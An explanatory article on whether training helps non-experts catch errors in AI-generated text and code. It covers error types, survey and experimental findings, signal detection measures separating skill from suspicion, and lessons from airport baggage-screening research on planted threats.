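# Training non-experts to catch errors in AI-generated work

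## What does catching an error in AI-generated work involve?

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots built on large language models, produce text, computer code and document summaries on request. Some of this output is wrong, and the person who requested it usually has to find the errors, often without knowing the subject well. For example, a manager may ask for code, or a paralegal for a summary of a medical file, that they could not have written correctly alone. Such a person is a non-expert reviewer, someone who checks work in a field where they could not reliably produce correct work themselves. The label depends on the field, so a heart surgeon who checks an AI-written tax return is presumably a non-expert reviewer too.

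Training is one possible way to help non-experts catch errors in AI-generated work. Whether it works depends on what checking involves, because a course can improve one part of checking without improving the others.

An invented example will help. An office assistant at a building-supplies firm receives a two-page summary of the national market for heat pumps, which an AI system wrote from a folder of briefing notes. The summary reads well and most of it is correct, but it has four mistakes:

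- It lists regional sales of 420, 310 and 180 thousand units and gives the total as 1,010 thousand, when the right figure is 910. This is a calculation error.
- It cites a trade association report that nobody ever published. This is a fabrication, which researchers usually call a hallucination.
- It leaves out that the household subsidy closes to new applicants in spring, although one of the notes in the folder mentions it. This is an omission.
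- It argues that household demand grew by 20% because manufacturers shipped 20% more units to wholesalers. This is a flawed inference.

Some experiments add contradictions, where one passage conflicts with another.

### The steps of detection

To catch any of these, the assistant has to decide to check, look in the right place, know or find out what would be correct, and then act on the doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on inaccurate AI answers, similarly separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and from reliance. It points out that people can check an answer without finding the error, or doubt an answer and use it anyway. Nearly every experiment in the review measured reliance, but few measured skepticism or verification directly. A typical result therefore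 shows that people accepted a wrong answer, which the field calls overreliance, but not whether they never looked for the error or looked and missed it.

Whether people check AI output does not depend mainly on knowing that AI systems make mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never do. Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with another source. The 25% is probably an undercount, since respondents had no list of methods to choose from. The 75% may well be too high, because people tend to describe themselves as careful. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM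 Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, reports a similar spread: 38% of its participants said they always verify, about half said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do.

Records of actual use suggest that people check less when the output looks finished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* covers anonymised conversations with its Claude chatbot, nearly 10,000 according to The Decoder. When Claude produced a document, an app or a similar artifact, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning, 3.7 points less likely to verify facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. The differences are small, and the data would not include checks that users made in another browser tab.

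What triggers the check also matters. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, and the researchers worry that this lets subtle errors through. This approach would not help the assistant much, because the wrong total looks like any other total, the invented report has a plausible title, and nothing in the text signals that the subsidy is missing.

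Once someone has decided to check AI-generated work, they still have to locate the error. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured this step separately in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They showed 50 people a language model's worked reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems, in six layouts. The researchers had planted errors in some of the otherwise correct reasoning. Participants had to point to the faulty step and choose the type of error from five options, only two of which the researchers had used, so a vague sense that something was wrong would not count as finding the error. People preferred layouts with an explicit plan or a list of subproblems, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step reasoning, and the layouts they preferred led to more false alarms on correct work. With 50 participants the ranking of layouts is tentative, but it suggests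 that reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which layouts help them.

The last step, acting on a doubt, can fail even in someone who would have got the answer right alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer, and access to AI advice, most of it wrong, nearly eliminated their willingness to do so. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for wrong ones. Paying for accuracy partly reversed the effect. If that result holds outside the laboratory, a course also has to change people's motivation. For the assistant, acting on a doubt means deleting a sentence or bothering a colleague, and both are easy to put off.

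### What it takes to catch each kind of error

Catching the wrong total requires only inspection, because all three regional figures are on the page and anyone who adds them up will see the problem. Contradictions are similar, since both conflicting statements are in the text.

Inspection works less well for omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People flagged 69% of the explanations with contradictions, 66% of those with hallucinations and 39% of those with omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations that had no error. This false-alarm rate matters because a course that only makes people more suspicious will raise it along with the catch rate, the share of faulty items flagged. The hallucination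 figure should not be applied to the invented trade report, because participants could look at the picture and see that a detail in the explanation was not there, whereas the assistant has nothing on the page to compare the citation with.

Checking a citation requires looking outside the text, by searching for the cited report and trying to open it. Checking computer code requires running a test. Non-experts can check AI-generated answers fairly well when they have the right source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public judged AI-extracted answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants who had the full article judged 86% of the answers correctly and took about 46 seconds per correct judgment. A second group saw only the three most relevant paragraphs and did about as well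 in 33 seconds.

A third group saw an explanation by another AI model, and took 25 seconds. Its overall accuracy was 81%, not significantly lower, but the published averages imply that participants caught roughly 74% of errors with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 40% with the AI explanation. This was a harsh test, because Irons and colleagues had instructed the explaining model to justify whatever answer it received. Still, an outside check is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the work being checked. All three groups were also less accurate when an answer combined several parts of the article, such as a list of threats or a main finding, and most of a market summary combines information in this way.

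The missing subsidy needs an outside check too, but a more laborious one. The assistant would have to read the folder and ask, of each fact in it, whether the summary ought to contain it. Knowing the field does not remove that labour. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites earlier work in which physicians reviewed without the source document and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. (If the fact is missing from the folder as well, only someone who follows the trade would notice.)

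The inference about demand is different again, because every fact in it may be true. The assistant could open the source, confirm that shipments rose by 20%, and feel reassured. To see the error, the assistant would have to know that wholesalers sometimes build up stock, so shipments can rise while households buy no more than before. Breakthrough Journal's commentary *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues more generally that a person who lacks a mental model of a sound answer cannot judge whether the output is strong or weak, and may not recognise a failure after it has happened. Non-experts are at the greatest disadvantage with this kind of error, and how much of that disadvantage remains after training is a separate question.

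### Why AI output is hard to check

Careless human reports often contain clumsy sentences or an obvious gap where the writer got stuck. AI output mostly lacks such signs. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. When Park and colleagues reworded their explanations to sound more confident, with phrases such as "it is evident that", people detected fewer errors, but their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust hardly changed. So readers may not notice that the tone has affected them.

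AI output is also mostly right, which discourages checking. To prepare their materials, Irons and colleagues had a fairly small model extract fifteen answers from the conservation articles. All fifteen were accurate, so the prevalence of errors, meaning the share of items under review that contain one, was zero. The researchers had to prompt the model for plausible wrong answers to give people something to catch. A reviewer who sees only accurate answers learns to expect that checking will find nothing. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they had stopped checking because the answers kept being right. Skipping the check is a reasonable risk for any single answer, but a reviewer who does it for a year of market summaries will miss the rare error.

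Checking also takes time. At 46 seconds per claim, a summary with forty claims takes about half an hour to verify, which may be longer than the assistant would have needed to find a decent summary elsewhere. One respondent in the survey wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". If the assistant skips the checking, somebody else may have to do it. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that under-verified AI work shifts verification to the people who receive it, such as managers, clients, teachers and judges, and that the usual productivity measures leave this out because they cover only the person who used the AI. Legal responsibility tends to stay with the organisation or professional that passed the error on. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information,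 and courts in several jurisdictions that sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations.

### Four kinds of training

Attempts to make people better at catching errors fall into four kinds. None of them teaches the field itself, so they are unlikely to help the assistant much with the inference about wholesalers, unless they prompt the assistant to ask someone who knows.

Practice on planted errors has people search work that contains known mistakes and then shows them what they missed. It should mainly help them look in the right place. The closest evidence on AI output comes from an introductory programming course. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students whose software replaced correct AI-written code with a slightly faulty version. But the software also ran tests and told students when the code failed, so they did not have to decide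 for themselves that something was wrong. The study compared responses to planted and natural bugs, which cannot show whether practice raises the catch rate. Older trials tested that, but with airport screeners looking for weapons in X-ray images, so they are only indirect evidence about AI-generated work.

A checklist directs the reviewer to specific checks, such as whether the totals add up, whether each cited source exists, and what the notes contain that the summary does not. It can also prompt the reviewer to look for omissions, which nothing on the page will do. The evidence on checklists is also indirect, because it comes largely from reviewers at scientific journals, who were checking manuscripts by human authors and mostly knew the field.

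Instruction in critical evaluation explains how language models work and fail, and teaches people to question an answer before they use it. It aims to make them more likely to check and more willing to act on a doubt. Some of the evidence is direct but short-term. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave a two-hour workshop to pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French school and tested them two days later on science problems with a chatbot. Pupils who had attended were less likely to accept a badly specified prompt suggested by the researchers (51.5% against 66.7%), and more likely to ask a follow-up question after using such a prompt. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual pupils at random. They also left out of the workshop the checking of facts against outside sources, which is the step that would expose the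 invented report.

Exposure to failed output is the simplest of the four. People see wrong AI answers and learn that the answers were wrong, which is meant to influence whether they check AI output. *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024) describes a workshop in which pupils guessed which ChatGPT answers were incorrect before the organisers told them. Experiments on exposure use AI output but do not always measure error detection. For instance, the hypotheses of *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) concern how much people reduce their use of an AI tool after seeing it err, and someone can use a tool less without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

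Research on warnings suggests that such examples may need to show where a particular system tends to fail. In the review by Blanchard and colleagues, descriptions of a system's typical failures improved error detection in three domains, whereas a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. A reviewer who has seen several invented citations knows to check the citations, but a general warning doesn't help a reviewer decide which of forty claims to check.

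## How can better detection be told apart from more suspicion?

A course that only makes people more suspicious also raises their catch rate, so a higher catch rate alone does not prove that they have learned anything. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate growing skill from growing suspicion. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI systems and have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

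### The four outcomes and the two measures

A reviewer who decides whether to flag an item can be right or wrong in two ways:

- Flagging a faulty item is a hit.
- Leaving a faulty item alone is a miss.
- Flagging a correct item is a false alarm.
- Leaving a correct item alone is a correct rejection.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate cover all four outcomes, because a faulty item the reviewer does not flag is a miss, and a correct item the reviewer does not flag is a correct rejection.

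The theory assumes that the reviewer feels some doubt about each item. Faulty items cause more doubt on average, but the amounts overlap because some errors look fine and some correct claims look odd. On a graph with doubt along the horizontal axis, correct items form one bell curve and faulty items form another, further to the right. The reviewer flags everything above a certain level of doubt, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Training can therefore change the catch rate by moving the curves apart, which is learning, or by moving the criterion, which only changes how readily the reviewer flags items.

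Two formulas estimate these from the observed rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z (NORM.S.INV in a spreadsheet) turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, so a reviewer who cannot tell faulty items from correct ones has a d′ of 0. Response bias, c, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A reviewer who is reluctant to flag items has a positive c, and one who flags readily has a negative c.

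### A worked example

Suppose that two people start a course with the same results and finish it with the same catch rate.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before training | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Trainee A, after | 70% | 38% | 0.83 | −0.11 |
| Trainee B, after | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

Before training, z(50%) is 0 and z(20%) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of 0.84 and a c of 0.42. For Trainee A, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(38%) is −0.31, so d′ is 0.83, almost unchanged. Trainee A has only become more suspicious. Trainee B catches as many errors as Trainee A but flags no more correct items than before training. Trainee B's d′ rises to 1.37, which shows that detection has improved. A test made up only of faulty items would give the two trainees identical scores. A reanalysis of trials of misinformation games found that players changed in much the same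 way as Trainee A.

Trainee B's c also fell, from 0.42 to 0.16, although the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. The value of c is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the curves for correct and faulty items. The criterion did not move relative to the correct items, but the curve for faulty items shifted to the right, which moved the midpoint closer to the criterion. So a lower c after training does not prove that people raise more false alarms.

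A graph of catch rate against false-alarm rate shows the same thing. As a reviewer of fixed ability flags more readily, their results move along a curve from the bottom left, where they flag nothing, to the top right, where they flag everything. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and as *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* points out, accuracy measured by d′ is the same at every point on it. Trainee A has moved along the original curve, while Trainee B has moved to a higher one. The area under the curve is the probability that a reviewer doubts a randomly chosen faulty item more than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never confuses the two. Here it is about 0.72 before training, and afterwards it is still about 0.72 for Trainee A but about 0.83 for Trainee B.

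Bias can change even when overall accuracy does not. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without AI help. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to c.

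### The measures in a real training study

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, calculated both measures for a course on telling AI-generated images from photographs. This task differs from the error detection discussed so far, but the statistics work the same way, with an AI-generated image as the item to flag. Thirty-two US government intelligence analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute presentation on typical flaws such as malformed hands, garbled lettering and inconsistent shadows, and then judged 40 more. Their d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), which means they got better at telling the images apart, while c fell by 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Earlier courses had more mixed results. In one that Kamali and colleagues cite, trainees became nearly 20 percentage points better at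 identifying AI-generated faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones.

The paper's regression table suggests that the analysts improved mainly on AI-generated images, although the paper attributes their gain mainly to photographs, on which it reports a 14.2-point rise in accuracy. Half the analysts saw one set of images before the presentation and another set after it, and the other half saw them in the reverse order. The 14.2 points are the difference between the changes in the two halves, which mostly reflects how much harder one set was than the other. It is more informative to compare accuracy on the same set with and without training. Accuracy on photographs was 67% without training and 71% with it for one set, and 61% and 63% for the other. On AI-generated images, the gains were about 9 and 7 points. The overall improvement was therefore nearer 5 or 6 points than the 9 that the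 paper reports, and it came mostly from catching more AI-generated images, as the changes in d′ and c also imply. The training still worked, and false alarms did not increase, but this is weaker evidence than the reported 14.2 points that a course can make people less suspicious of genuine material.

### What happens when errors are rare

Tests often contain as many faulty items as correct ones, but most items in everyday AI output are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are faulty.

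| | Errors caught | Correct items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before training | 25 | 190 | 12% |
| Trainee A, after | 35 | 361 | 9% |
| Trainee B, after | 35 | 190 | 16% |

Even Trainee B is wrong about five flags in six. With the same skill, 78% of Trainee B's flags would be right on a test where half the items were faulty. The difference comes from the 950 correct items, which produce many false alarms even at a modest rate. For half of Trainee B's flags to be right at this prevalence, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to below 4%. A colleague who has to follow up the flags might well stop taking them seriously long before the rate fell that far. These figures also hold only if people stay just as alert when errors are rare, which research on airport screeners gives reason to doubt.

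Simple percentages are a poor measure of skill here. Someone who flags nothing judges 95% of these items correctly, compared with about 80% for Trainee B. The share of flags that are right is also misleading, because it tends to rise when people merely become more cautious about flagging. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in legal research. Researchers relied on the diagnosticity ratio, which mixes eyewitnesses' ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones with their readiness to identify someone. Their results had suggested that eyewitnesses were better at telling them apart when they saw the suspects one at a time rather than together.

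### When more suspicion is worth having

Still, Trainee A's course may have been worth the money. Per 1,000 items, Trainee A catches 10 more errors than before training and raises 171 more false alarms. That is a net gain if a missed error does more than about 17 times as much harm as a false alarm. If each false alarm takes five minutes to check, the extra ones take about 14 hours, or nearly an hour and a half for each additional error caught. That is probably too much time for an internal market summary, but it may be justified for a court filing, where one invented citation can lead to sanctions.

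The break-even point depends heavily on the share of items that are faulty. If 30% were faulty, as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues on conservation articles, a miss would need to be only about twice as harmful as a false alarm for Trainee A's shift to be worthwhile. If half were faulty, the shift would be worthwhile even if both errors were equally harmful.

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, combine signal detection theory with the economics of risky choices, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The best criterion then depends on three things, which *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out as the probability of a signal, the sensitivity of the observer, and the ratio of costs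 to benefits. If a miss costs K times as much as a false alarm, correct decisions cost nothing, and p is the prevalence of errors, the best value of c is:

c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × K)] / d′

At a prevalence of 5% and a d′ of 0.84, a reviewer should flag almost nothing if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the best c is 0. If it is 50 times as bad, the reviewer should be suspicious enough to catch 94% of the errors, which means also flagging 77% of the correct items. It would then be simpler to have someone else check everything. Choosing the right level of suspicion cannot make up for little ability to tell good work from bad, although choosing the wrong level can make the results worse.

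An employer who wants only a shift in bias may not need a course, because a study of airport screeners shows that an instruction may be enough.

### When d′ misleads

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) tested whether d′ stays the same when only people's readiness to flag changes. In the first experiment, 31 professional screeners inspected 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. For half of the test, the screeners decided as they would at work. For the other half, they were told to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners hardly changed their behaviour, so the researchers analysed the other 21.

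Among those 21, the catch rate for familiar items rose from 79% to 90%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. If only the criterion had moved, d′ should have stayed the same, but it fell from 2.25 to 2.01. For items the screeners had not seen in training, it fell from 1.63 to 1.27. The screeners are unlikely to have become worse at their job, since they took longer over each bag and eye-tracking showed that they looked at the prohibited items about as often as before.

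The more likely cause is that the formula for d′ assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. Prohibited items vary a lot in how easy they are to recognise, so bags that contain one probably produce a wider spread of doubt than harmless bags do. If their curve is wider, lowering the criterion adds hits more slowly than the formula assumes, so d′ drops even though ability has not changed.

Sterchi and colleagues propose a measure called d_a, which allows for unequal widths:

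d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the curve for correct items divided by that of the curve for faulty items. When s is 1, d_a is the same as d′. With s set to 0.6, a value taken from earlier research, d_a hardly changed for familiar items (2.03 and 2.08), and the small drop for new ones (1.28 to 1.19) was not significant. In a second experiment, the researchers estimated s directly by asking 124 screeners how confident they were in each decision, which gives several points on each person's ROC curve from a single test. The average s was 0.54 and the median 0.50. The researchers recommend reporting d_a with s at 0.5 alongside d′, because the true value of s for X-ray inspection usually lies between 0.5 and 1.

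The verdict on Trainee A in the worked example assumed equal widths. If s is instead 0.5, someone who starts out catching 50% of errors with a 20% false-alarm rate, and only becomes more suspicious, should catch about 61% of errors when their false-alarm rate reaches 38%. Trainee A caught 70%. On this assumption, Trainee A's d_a rose from 0.53 to 0.86, so the course did improve their detection, though Trainee B still did better, at 1.20. The reverse mistake is also possible, because a course that makes people more reluctant to flag errors can raise d′ without improving their skill.

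Errors in AI-generated work probably vary in difficulty as well. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the overall rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions and about 0.7 for omissions. However, Sterchi and colleagues expect s to move towards 1 when people are not very good at the task, which is true of many non-expert reviewers. They also warn that their results may not apply even to medical X-rays. It would be unwise to treat 0.5 as a measured value for AI summaries.

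More recent work strengthens the case against relying on d′ alone. Levi and colleagues simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two groups had equal ability but different bias, and counted how often each measure wrongly found a difference in ability. A valid measure should do so about 5% of the time. Percent correct, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, d′ and the area under an ROC curve drawn through the observed points all failed this test, while d_a did quite well. This casts doubt on Sterchi and colleagues' suggestion that the area under the curve is a reasonable alternative when confidence ratings are available. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* shows how large the distortion in d′ can be. In its example, an observer with some real ability (a d_a of 0.39) can have a d′ of zero just because they say yes very readily.

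### What a sound training study needs

All of these calculations need a false-alarm rate, which can't be measured unless the test includes correct items. The test also needs enough of them, because with only ten, a single false alarm moves the rate by 10 percentage points. Sterchi and colleagues advise looking at the two raw rates first, since a higher catch rate with fewer false alarms is an improvement on any of these measures. The more elaborate measures are for cases where both rates rise or both fall. If participants also rate their confidence, researchers can estimate s instead of assuming it.

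A study also needs a control group that takes the same tests without the training, because taking a test is itself practice. In Benk and Miller's experiment, d′ was higher on the last ten puzzles than on the first ten in every group, including the one without AI help, probably in part because people received feedback on the first ten. Kamali and colleagues had no group that judged both sets of images without the presentation in between, so some of the 5 or 6 points gained may come from practice. They swapped the order of the sets, which controlled for differences in difficulty but not for practice.

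The test should include kinds of error that people did not practise. The screeners in the first X-ray experiment, working as they normally would, caught 79% of the prohibited items that they knew from training and 58% of the unfamiliar ones, with the same false-alarm rate of 9%. The unfamiliar items may have been harder to begin with, which would explain some of the gap, but a test on familiar items alone would have overstated how well the screeners detected prohibited items. A course that practises wrong totals and invented citations should therefore also test people on another kind of error, such as a missing subsidy. The individual examples should be new as well. Five of the images in the analysts' test had already appeared in the presentation, though leaving them out did not weaken the result.

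Most courses aim to change how people work months later, so trainers should test people again after a delay, without the help they had during training. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), for instance, found that conversations with an AI system made people believe less misinformation but left them with no lasting skill at telling true from false. Kamali and colleagues tested their analysts only right after the presentation.

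Researchers can measure detection by planting errors, because they then know where the errors are, but the results depend on which errors they plant. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some wrong ratings that the researchers had planted. The experts detected 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. A course could therefore appear to work simply because its final test had bigger errors. Detection also did not lead to much correction. The experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI rating was wrong and in 17% of cases where it was right, so it is worth recording what people do about an error as well as whether they notice it.

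Planted errors can also look artificial, which makes them easier to catch. Airports insert artificial threats into X-ray images of real bags, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* examined visual artefacts and implausible scenarios in 600 such images. At the airport that supplied them, screeners caught 88% of the artificial threats on average, and these flaws may have made some of them easier to spot. A study of AI output should therefore include natural errors, meaning mistakes the system made by itself. These are harder to work with because experts have to find them first, any item whose error they miss will be counted as correct, and a good system may make very few. Irons and colleagues found none in their first fifteen answers. Researchers would probably need to collect a lot of output to get enough natural errors, and they should report catch rates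 for natural and planted errors separately.

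## Does practice on planted errors help? The case of airport screeners

Many countries require airports to plant images of fictional weapons in the X-rays that screeners inspect, and psychologists have studied similar searches in the laboratory for more than twenty years. Planted threats seem to help people catch rare threats, but mainly when the real threats resemble the planted ones.

### How threat image projection works

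A screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and either clears it or sends the bag for a search. Threat image projection adds a fictional threat to some of these images:

1. The software picks a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library.
2. It merges this with the image of a real passenger's bag, and adjusts the colour and brightness to suit the objects that overlap the threat.
3. The screener clears or flags the bag without being told that the threat is fictional.
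4. Feedback follows at once, so a screener who flags the bag learns that the threat was a projection.
5. The system logs the response and works out each screener's catch rate.

At many European airports, screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before inspecting bags again. Projection makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and shows the airport who is struggling. Its score is only a catch rate, though, so a screener may score higher just by being more suspicious of every bag.

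The method also depends on projections that look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged that 24% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems, which were much more common when the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag or suitcase (8%).

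Those figures may overstate how much screeners notice at work, because the raters had just had an hour's introduction to the flaws. When the researchers asked more generally whether an image looked artificial, the raters said yes for only 14% of the images. Still, learning to recognise badly pasted guns doesn't help a screener find real ones.

### Why people miss rare threats

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in artificial baggage images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists later studies that found the same low-prevalence effect with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

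People miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to say they have found something. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, response bias moved towards "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity hardly changed. The true shift is probably smaller, since small studies reported the biggest shifts, which often happens when journals favour striking results. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people also search less thoroughly when targets are rare, looking at fewer objects in each image.

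The rarest threats are the hardest to catch. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in the smartphone game Airport Scanner and found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items.

Feedback does not necessarily help. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift in bias was larger in experiments where people learned after every item whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Projection avoids this by giving screeners feedback on bags that contain a fictional threat.

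Several other remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and his collaborators to help people catch rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one raised the catch rate. In that attempt, people searched for a long time without feedback, but with occasional short bursts in which targets were common and they received feedback. The bursts also led to more false alarms, so at least part of the gain came from people flagging more readily.

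Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, then tried a burst on 125 new US screeners. The screeners inspected five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common and the screeners got feedback. The screeners caught a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Everyone saw the sets in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from ordinary practice. It is also unclear how long the effect of a burst lasts, as Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports only that a similar laboratory exercise protected people "at least for a while".

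### What planted targets change

Airports scatter projected threats through the working day instead of presenting them in a burst. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether this works as well. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among lopsided Ls on screens of 12 shapes. Only 10% of the screens had a T. Each student completed one block of 250 screens without feedback, and another block with 50 added screens that gave feedback. For half the students, the added screens came in a burst in the middle of the block, and half of these screens had a T. For the other students, the added screens, which the researchers call probe trials, all had a T and appeared at random points in the block. After each probe trial, the program circled the T in red, whether or not the student had found it.

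Both methods raised the catch rate on the ordinary screens, with no significant difference between them. Students also spent about a quarter of a second longer before deciding that a screen had no T.

Planted targets were frequent in this experiment, making up one screen in six and raising the share of screens with a T from 10% to 25%. Becker and colleagues also measured the benefit in the same block as the planted screens. The experiment therefore shows that people catch more while planted targets keep appearing, but not that they would continue to catch more afterwards, which a training course would need to achieve.

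The researchers think sensitivity improved, because students caught more targets without raising more false alarms. But false alarms were below 2.2% in every condition, since a T is hard to confuse with an L once someone looks at it. With so few false alarms, students could have become more willing to flag things without this being visible in the results. Greater willingness to flag things was visible in the harder baggage task that Wolfe and his collaborators used, where harmless objects can look like weapons.

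**Planted targets mainly helped with targets of the same kind.** In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. When all the probes contained one letter, students became much better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. They improved slightly at finding a letter even when only 20% of the probes contained it. This is the most important result for anyone who wants to plant errors in other kinds of work, because people may get no better at catching types of error that were not planted.

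**The probes changed where people looked.** Becker and colleagues' third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students, with 80% of the probes containing one letter and 20% the other. The catch rate rose from 68% to 76%. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the more common planted letter, but they did not inspect more shapes before giving up. Misses in which the student never looked at the target fell from 18% of targets to 12.5%, while misses in which the student looked at the target but failed to recognise it did not change significantly.

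**Probes worked even without feedback.** In the fourth experiment, 81 students saw the same mix of probes, but for some the probes looked exactly like ordinary screens and came without feedback. The average catch rate rose from 69% to 74%, and the rise did not depend significantly on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes help mainly by making people think that targets are more common. This is a plausible inference, but they do not report asking anyone how common the targets seemed.

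They still recommend feedback, partly because students who received it had a higher catch rate overall (75% against 68%). That gap is hard to interpret because it includes the block without probes, which many students completed before they received feedback, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Feedback also appeared to help with the less common planted letter, but only on a one-sided test. A better reason to give feedback is that students without it missed about 30% of the probes, and a probe they don't notice can't change their expectations.

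### How much training, and how far it transfers

Screeners also practise away from the checkpoint, on computer programs that show them X-ray images of bags. European rules require at least six hours of this training and testing every six months. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Halbherr and colleagues that followed 5,717 screeners for four years. Detection improved with the logarithm of training hours, with large gains up to around 50 hours.

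On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of the hours brings the same gain, so going from 25 to 50 hours adds as much as going from 5 to 10. The gains never stop, but each one takes more hours than the last. At the European minimum, 50 hours would take about four years. Screeners who train more may also be more motivated or more likely to stay in the job, so training may not account for the whole curve. Even so, it is doubtful that a short workshop could take people very far on a task like this.

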